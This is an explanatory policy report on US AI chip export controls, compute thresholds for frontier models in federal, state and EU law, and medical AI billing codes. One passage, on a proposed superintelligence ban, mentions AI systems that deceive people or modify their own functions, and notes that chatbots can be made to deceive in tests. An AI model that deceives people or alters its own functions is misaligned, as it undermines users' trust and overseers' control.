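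Supporters of the change argue that Chinese companies will buy from Chinese chipmakers if they can't buy from Nvidia, and that the United States is better off if they depend on American products. Opponents argue that China has trouble making enough good chips, so each H200 adds to what its AI companies can do. The dispute is largely about how quickly Chinese factories can increase production, which can't be judged from an American chip's TPP. The 50 percent cap is a compromise on quantity, but it allows more exports to China as American purchases grow.

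### Renting chips from abroad

An older classification decision let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries despite these rules. In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Japanese company with 2,000 H100s in an Osaka data centre could, for example, lawfully rent them to a company in Shenzhen that needed a licence to own even one. The 2009 opinion made sense when cloud computing mostly meant storage and ordinary business software, and few people outside the trade had reason to notice it.

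BIS closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule adds an end-use control, which regulates the chips according to what the recipient will do with them, rather than reclassifying remote access as an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo.

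The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s:

- 757 H100s: 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824, below the limit
- 758 H100s: 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656, above the limit

The Osaka data centre could therefore rent at most 757 H100s to the Shenzhen company without triggering the control. With B200s, it would reach the limit at 334 chips. The control covers chips in 3A090 and the computers built from them, so H20s would apparently not count.

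This is a small data centre by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same computation would take about five months on 757 H100s. The limit makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a leading 2026 model at a single foreign site, but still allows it to train one similar to a leading Chinese model from two years earlier.

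Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. It is less clear whether a Chinese customer could stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected companies. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

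The control still applies to the chips after their first sale. If the Osaka data centre opens with only Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to the Shenzhen company, it needs a licence to do so, even if it had no part in the original export. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control has no such exemption.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future purchases. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption matters to Chinese shopping and video companies with customers abroad. But the same chips can switch from recommending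 videos to training a language model within a day, so BIS will depend on data centres to know what their customers are running.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Morrison Foerster objects to another part of the rule, calling BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". The operators of those data centres had good reason to rely on the 2009 opinion because, although it was only guidance, it lasted 17 years and an industry grew up around it.

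### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US officials suspect one Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule covers Malaysia even though the country introduced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

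Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage as well as serving as a security measure, though American officials can also supervise those companies more easily. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

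All five countries had been in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally rescinded that rule, including its code for model weights. The countries that needed a licence before 2025 need one again. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the old rule: a licence exception for companies that make advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of a provision that applies US controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

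BIS also tightened a presumption about classification. Since January 2025, factories that make advanced logic chips have had to presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presented the procedures as help for factories and packaging companies that had asked how to comply. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is headquartered in a country to which exports need a licence. Classification normally starts from a product's specifications, but a factory can't easily test what a customer's chip is for, so the presumption depends on where the designer is based.

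### Who wrote the November rule

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, says that the Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

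Other departments often help to shape export controls, and Commerce is expected to consult them under the 2018 act. But the act gives the rulemaking power to Commerce, and BIS's licensing officers have to apply the text. They will also receive the public's comments, due by 19 January 2027. A company that objects to the 12,000,000 TPP limit will therefore be writing to an agency that has publicly attributed the number to somebody else. BIS gave no reason for the arrangement, which might reflect a disagreement within the administration about how far to restrict sales.

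The public had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, but the press covered the 132-page text the day it came out. Coverage included *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) and *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press story that a business newspaper in Fresno, California, carried that morning. The technical details get less attention. News reports give the limit in TPP, if at all, and a reader can't tell from "12 million" whether that means 700 chips or 700,000.

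### What lasted and what changed

| Part of the system | October 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 3A090 | 3A090 |
| Main measure | Operation rate × bit length, plus connection speed | The same product, now called TPP, plus performance density |
| Countries that need a licence | China | Several dozen, including five added in November |
| Policy on sales to China | Presumption of denial | Case by case below a TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s; otherwise presumption of denial |
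| Remote use by Chinese companies | Not controlled | Licence above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |

The Trump administration discarded its predecessor's most ambitious chip rule but kept the category and its measure, TPP. No statute required TPP, so officials could have dropped it too. Instead they used it to loosen the controls in January 2026 and to tighten them in November. TPP suits either purpose because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet.

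Convenience may therefore explain TPP's survival better than lock-in does, but BIS also kept TPP after its main weakness became obvious. Officials had to add memory speed by letter in April 2025 to cover the H20, and again as a separate limit in January 2026, and they still based the November rule on TPP alone. By then chip designs, factory procedures and licence conditions all referred to TPP, so replacing it would have meant rewriting them together, which is at least a mild form of lock-in.

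The individual thresholds have been much less stable. BIS dropped the connection-speed limit after about a year. It kept the 4,800 threshold in the 2023 revision but added lower limits for dense chips, and since January 2026 a chip with four times that score can be eligible for sale to China. Still, chips designed to meet a threshold can stay in use after BIS abandons it. Nvidia made the H800 only because of the 2022 criteria, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after BIS had closed the gap that allowed their sale.

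The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest failure. It was meant to shape for years where the world built its data centres, but its country groups and quotas disappeared before companies had to comply with them, and no later rule has restored them. The few provisions that survived were ones that existing controls already relied on or that BIS found useful for other reasons.

### Chip bills in Congress

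Congress has considered several bills that would take some of these decisions away from BIS. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it before the final vote in December. BIS's January 2026 rule allows exports only if they do not delay American orders, which is a weaker form of the requirement Congress had declined to enact.

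In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, having passed an earlier version in 2024. The act would give BIS express power to regulate remote access to controlled technology. The November rule instead relies on the 2018 act and controls the movement of chips, so BIS has to link the exporter's knowledge to the data centre's customers through a chain of reasoning. A statute that covered remote access directly would also apply to a data centre that never buys another American chip. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, nevertheless called the rule an "important step".

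In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Supporters introduced it soon after Trump's decision on the H200. Opponents argued that Congress is too slow and too political to judge individual sales.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export, so that the government could detect, for example, chips sold to Singapore but moved to Shanghai. The text as introduced defines the chips it covers by their ECCNs, including 3A090. If Congress passed it in that form, BIS's category would appear in a statute for the first time. BIS would still write the technical criteria, so it could add chips to the location requirement or remove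 them by editing the entry for 3A090.

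## 2023 to 2026: the training-compute threshold for advanced models

ECCN 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's export code for model weights, used a threshold of 10^26 computational operations in training. President Biden introduced that number in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, as a temporary test until the Commerce Department wrote a permanent one. Commerce never finished its version, and both the order and the export code are now gone. But the number is part of California law, and a New York statute that uses it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

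### What the number counts

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law or rule treats an AI model as advanced. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total covers all of training, however long it takes. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), wrongly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require about 100 billion H100 chips.

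Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs one multiply-accumulate step per parameter, which counts as two operations, as it does in TPP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

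Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the limit. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

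A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, does this for one training stage. Sixteen chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second each ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of that speed, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 operations. For the developer's larger model, using shares based on its own measurements instead of a flat 30 percent multiplied the estimate by about 2.2. That model used 4.6 × 10^23 operations, far below the thresholds for advanced models, but a developer near a threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the method.

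A company would need about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations on H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. That is 50,000 chips running for 58 days, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

### Executive Order 14110

The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company can't easily apply that definition to a model it hasn't built yet, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly.

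Until Commerce defined its own criteria, the 2023 executive order's reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do dangerous things. The order did not specify whether later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model) counted towards the total.

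The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. Three months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had called for rules on the most capable models, but its authors were not yet confident in any sufficiently precise definition. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary. It also gives an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known advanced model, which puts the threshold about 4.5 times higher. The White House probably wanted a round number above everything on the market, which would exempt existing products and apply to the next generation.

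No public record identifies who chose the threshold. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz alleged that the research organisation RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly the section containing the threshold. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order as a whole, and his allegation does not show that RAND chose the number.

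In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations within the next six months. BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. The agency took comments but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As late as February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above the limit. While the order was in force, its main test therefore seems to have applied only to models that companies were planning or still training.

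### An export code for model weights

BIS published ECCN 4E091 five days before Trump revoked the order. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the public reasoning for 10^26 that the order had left out. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and argued that controls below 10^26 would be ineffective, because weights of such models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered models of that size. Government experts also expected the next generation, at about 10^26, to make activities that threaten national security much easier. These reasons support a threshold just above the models of 2024, and would support a higher one every year.

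The code covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download, outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters could send controlled weights to users in 18 allied countries if those users met security conditions. For most other destinations, BIS would presume denial of license applications, because stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere.

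BIS also built in a limit that would rise without a new rule. The code did not cover a closed model if it was trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

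BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reports, and added no new restriction on exporting weights.

### California and New York copy the number

California's legislature began working with the threshold while the federal order was still in force. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold as a clear way to exclude models already known to be incapable of such harm.

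According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, the version of the bill that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with fewer operations. After companies complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the second test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

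A model had to meet both the operations threshold and the cost threshold, so falling chip prices would have removed some models from the bill's coverage over time. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to below about $1.40, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would no longer be covered. The final bill let a state agency reset the operations threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold.

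Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether the law should rely on cost and computation, or evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. His stronger objection may have been to the duties in SB 1047, since SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

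New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the $100 million cost requirement from SB 1047. The act also covered models made by distillation (training a new model on a stronger model's answers) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments keep the 10^26 threshold but replace the $100 million cost requirement with one based on the developer's revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

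By the time either governor signed, Trump had revoked the order that introduced the 10^26 threshold. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the number as having "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. This lock-in was weak, because nothing obliged the states to use the number and few companies had spent money to comply with it. But legislators needed a figure, developers had already been discussing this one for nearly two years, and it exempted almost every company that might have objected.

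### Europe's 10^25 and 10^23

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for a similar purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

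The European threshold is less decisive than the American one was. Biden's interim test covered a model if and only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities or number of users.

Officials chose the third number themselves. The act puts some duties on every general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but its articles define these models by their generality and give no figure. In April 2025 the Commission suggested 10^22 operations as an indicator. After a consultation, it raised this to 10^23 in its July guidelines, without a vote in Parliament, for models that can generate language, or can generate images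 or video from text. A model with one billion parameters would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. A model above 10^23 can still fall outside the category if it is too specialised, such as one that only transcribes speech.

### When somebody else adds more training

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations, of which the start-up performed only a seventh.

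| Text | Does it cover the start-up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | It did not specify how to count later training |
| SB 1047, final version | Probably not | Fine-tuning counted separately, and only if the original model was itself covered |
| ECCN 4E091 | No | It allowed at least 2 × 10^25 extra operations on published weights |
| SB 53 | Yes, read literally | It adds fine-tuning and other material changes to the original training |
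| EU guidelines | No | The start-up used less than a third of the original model's computation |

The European guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation, which would be 3 × 10^25 operations for this 9 × 10^25 model. The company that trained the original still has duties because its model is well above the EU threshold. California's count makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by splitting its training into stages, but it can also make a small company a "frontier developer" because of another company's training. Most of SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to a start-up, since its revenue is unlikely to reach $500 million.

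### The dispute over compute as a measure

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly point to timing. Developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training, so they can tell months in advance whether a law will apply, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often discover them only after training, or even after release. Another advantage is that a threshold that costs $100 million to reach spares universities and most small companies.

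Compute might also be useful outside AI statutes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as easy to measure and verify, which is true for the developer because it has the logs. A regulator usually has to rely on the developer's reported figure because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, neither the EU act nor Biden's order set up an independent technical means of checking it. Outsiders can only estimate the totals for most closed models.

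Critics object that compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute this way. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer. A reporting duty would not stop such a model, so his objection has more force against a licence requirement like 4E091.

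Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less useful. DeepSeek's V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 on several common tests, with about 15 percent of GPT-4's estimated training compute. V3 is under both the European and American thresholds. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, took slightly more computation than V3 and was much weaker. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said in 2024 that the measure was already becoming obsolete. He added that widely used products can do more harm than large experimental models that few people use.

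Models now also do much of their computation after training. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU act nor the Biden order addresses this. The paper suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question. Those figures are illustrative, but computation after training can replace some of the computation done during it, and no threshold on training alone can account for that.

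Distillation causes a similar problem, because the new model benefits from the large amount of computation used to train the old one, but that computation is not included in the new model's total. The EU act's preamble partly addresses this by including the computation used to generate artificial training data, though not the computation used to train the model that generated it.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models had crossed each threshold as of April 2025 and forecasts how many will have by the end of 2028.

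| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A category meant for a few exceptional models could therefore include dozens within about two years, many of them ordinary by then, while a small model with dangerous skills could remain outside it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California's working group on frontier models that both errors could occur at once.

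Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, concedes that the thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but calls it "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing. His reply works well for a law like SB 53, where a wrongly classified developer mostly has to write a report, but much less well for an export code that would have blocked sales to most of the world.

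### Updating clauses that nobody has used

Drafters expected the thresholds to go out of date, and nearly every text includes a way to change them. None of these provisions has yet changed a threshold in force.

Commerce came closest to changing the threshold under Biden's order. Its 2024 proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the network speed in a separate test for large data centres from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The rising limit in export-control code 4E091 ended when the code was removed.

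The EU act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, though Parliament or the Council can veto the change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the act contains no formula for updating the threshold, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. The Commission can change the 10^23 indicator more easily, by publishing new guidelines.

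California's state technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the training-compute threshold will remain at 10^26 operations unless the legislature passes another law. LawAI had warned that California would probably leave updating mechanisms out of its policy unless somebody championed them, and the state adopted a fairly weak one.

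A compute threshold has stronger legal protection when the legislature sets it. Van Arsdale and Frazier warn that an agency that defined "frontier AI" without clear authority from Congress could lose in court under the major questions doctrine, which requires such authority before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. California's legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the statute, so nobody can challenge it on that ground.

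### Federal policy turns to capabilities

Recent federal proposals rely more on what a model can do. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as an effort to speed up AI innovation and improve security. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order is meant to give the government an early look at what frontier models can do, because tools that find security flaws will also reach criminals. The order provides for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities but does not authorise mandatory licensing.

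The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers the benchmark a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The benchmark does measure something closer to the danger, but officials can use it only on a model that already exists. Because no license is required, a poor result would not by itself stop a release.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the proposal would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. Many existing chatbots can be made to deceive someone in a test, so the proposed AI department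 would have to decide how much deception counts. A compute threshold avoids that decision but measures something less relevant.

A bipartisan pair of House members has drafted a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. EY (2026) reports that it would require outside audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers. It is still a discussion draft, so its sponsors can change which developers it covers. The White House also wants a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If Congress or the courts set aside the California and New York statutes, the 10^26 threshold would lose its remaining legal force in the United States.

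## 2019 to 2026: insurance billing codes and liability exclusions

Private organisations wrote the main American insurance categories for AI, which affect businesses through payments and contracts even though no legislature voted on them. A compute threshold, by contrast, has no legal force until a president, an agency or a legislature adopts it. A panel run by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, writes the billing codes that health insurers use to identify the service a patient received. Verisk, a data company, drafts standard forms for liability insurance, which pays when a business has to compensate someone it harmed. A clinic may be unable to afford an AI program that has no suitable code, and a business whose policy includes one of Verisk's new forms may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself.

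### How a medical service gets a code and a price

American doctors describe their work to insurers with the AMA's Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list of five-character codes. Federal rules under a 1996 health insurance law require these codes in electronic claims, which gives a private list legal force. A new service usually goes through three stages before Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays a national price for it:

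1. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel decides whether to create a code. According to Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, it considers published research, how widely doctors use the service and whether the FDA has authorised the product. Permanent codes belong to Category I. Newer services often get a temporary Category III code, which lets doctors record the service but does not guarantee payment, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes.
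2. A second AMA committee, the RUC, recommends values for the doctor's work and for direct costs such as equipment and staff time.
3. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets the price in its annual fee rule after taking public comments.

The RUC made 185 recommendations for 2022. CMS adopted the committee's values for doctors' work in 77 percent of cases and nearly all its advice on direct costs, according to the American Medical Association's *CY 2022 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2021). Doctors therefore strongly influence their own fees, although the RUC publishes its minutes and voting records, and CMS can reject its advice. That influence extends beyond Medicare because private insurers often set fees as a percentage of Medicare's.

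Medicare gives each service a number of relative value units for the doctor's work, the practice's costs and liability insurance, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. In 2022 that amount was about $34.61, so Medicare paid about $52 for a service worth 1.5 units. An exam that no doctor interprets has no units for a doctor's work, so nearly all of its price has to come from the practice's costs.

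### From a new code to a contact-lens price

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease. It did not fit the existing billing codes for remote retinal imaging, which were written for images that a person reviews. In May 2019 the CPT panel created code 92229 for automated analysis, and doctors could use it from 2021. The code describes the service rather than the brand, so clinics can also use it to bill for competing products.

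CMS declined to set a national price for 2021 or to accept the RUC's recommendation. It left pricing to the private contractors that process Medicare claims in each region, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule* (2020) reported. Their prices for the same exam varied widely. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code* lists $54.51 in Florida but $28.42 in Kentucky, which had the country's fifth-highest rate of diabetes among adults.

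Medicare's pricing method is poorly suited to software. CMS counts a camera or a nurse's time as a direct cost of an exam, but it has usually treated software and licence fees as overhead. It estimated overhead from a survey of medical practices in 2007 and 2008, when few practices paid for software per patient. Software is a large part of the cost of the exam billed under code 92229.

In November 2021, CMS priced code 92229 by matching it to code 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens, because the two services cost about the same in total. Health Policy Alternatives' *HPA Summary of CY 2022 PFS Final Rule Part I* (2021) reports that CMS considered the match appropriate "even if the services provided are very different". Many commenters supported the price, but several argued that software used for one particular service should count as a direct cost. CMS acknowledged that it had sometimes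 made such exceptions but said it would keep using such comparisons while it reviewed its method. Unlike CMS, which compared only costs, the FDA classifies a new product by comparing it with older products that have a similar use.

From January 2022, Medicare paid between $45 and $64 for the exam, depending partly on region. In 2026 the national rate was $46.76, compared with $30.39 for a remote exam that a doctor interprets, according to *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates*, a table from the retinal camera maker Optos.

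The maker of IDx-DR had its own way of arriving at a price. Abràmoff, who created the program, describes it in the 2022 paper and discloses his financial interest:

price per patient = current payment per exam × share of patients who have the exam

Medicare paid about $175 for an eye specialist's exam, and about 30 percent of its patients with diabetes had one. The formula multiplies these figures to get $52.50, and the company settled on about $55. Medicare was spending $5,250 on exams for every 100 patients, and at $52.50 each it could pay for all 100 to be examined for the same money. The calculation leaves out the cost of treating the additional disease that the exams would find. A payment of $46.76 might disappoint the company, since it is about 15 percent less than the $55 it had planned on.

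### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

In 2022 the American Medical Association added a classification of medical AI to its code book, with three categories based on how much of the work the software does.

| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects something relevant but does not analyse it | Interprets and reports | Marking a suspicious area on a mammogram |
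| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data in a clinically useful way | Interprets and reports | Calculating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | Is not needed for the conclusion | The eye exam under 92229 |

*Ophthalmology and Optometry Coding Alert*, published by AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, adds that the autonomous category has three levels, based on the doctor's involvement. At the first level, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment and a doctor has to act on it. At the second, the software starts the next step but gives the doctor a chance to override it. At the third, it begins treatment, which continues unless a doctor objects.

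The AMA classifies software by how work is divided between doctor and machine, whereas the FDA classifies devices by risk. A program that adjusts insulin doses and one that screens for a mild skin condition could both fall into the AMA's autonomous category, although a mistake by the first could kill someone. The AMA's approach makes sense for a fee schedule that pays for doctors' work. It also suits an organisation of doctors, whose income depends partly on how much of that work they keep.

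The categories' names now appear in the billing codes, although the categories do not determine a price. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists Category III codes for an "assistive" analysis of heart recordings and an "autonomous" system that recommends insulin doses. A company that applies for a code therefore has to decide how much of the doctor's job to claim its product does.

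### Whether codes increase use

By December 2024 only two machine-learning products had permanent (Category I) codes, the eye exam and the analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. A 2023 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford University, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found that only these two uses of AI reached 10,000 claims between 2018 and mid-2023. The panel expects widespread use before it grants a permanent code, and the heart analysis reached 10,000 claims under temporary codes, so permanent codes may not be what made the products popular. Payment and use probably encourage each other.

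A billing code with a national price has not made AI screening routine. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. Two of those years came before the code took effect, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the code helped. A clinic has to buy a camera, train its staff and find an eye specialist for patients who test positive, and a small practice may decide that a price of around $50 is not enough to justify doing so.

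Medicare pays hospitals a single amount for a whole stroke admission, whether or not they use AI. In 2020 CMS approved an extra payment for Viz.ai's stroke software, which *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* puts at up to $1,040 per patient. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that such payments last only three years, cover at most 65 percent of the technology's cost and apply only when the hospital loses money on the patient's stay. A hospital that adopted the software for the extra payment would have to find the money elsewhere once the payment ended.

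### Standard insurance forms and state review

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers common claims such as a customer's fall in a shop. According to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most insurers build on. An insurer can change a policy by attaching an endorsement, a standard form that widens or narrows the cover. ISO's endorsements are optional, but in *AEye on Coverage* (2026), Jones Day expected many insurers to adopt ISO's AI exclusions because insurers rely so heavily on its wording.

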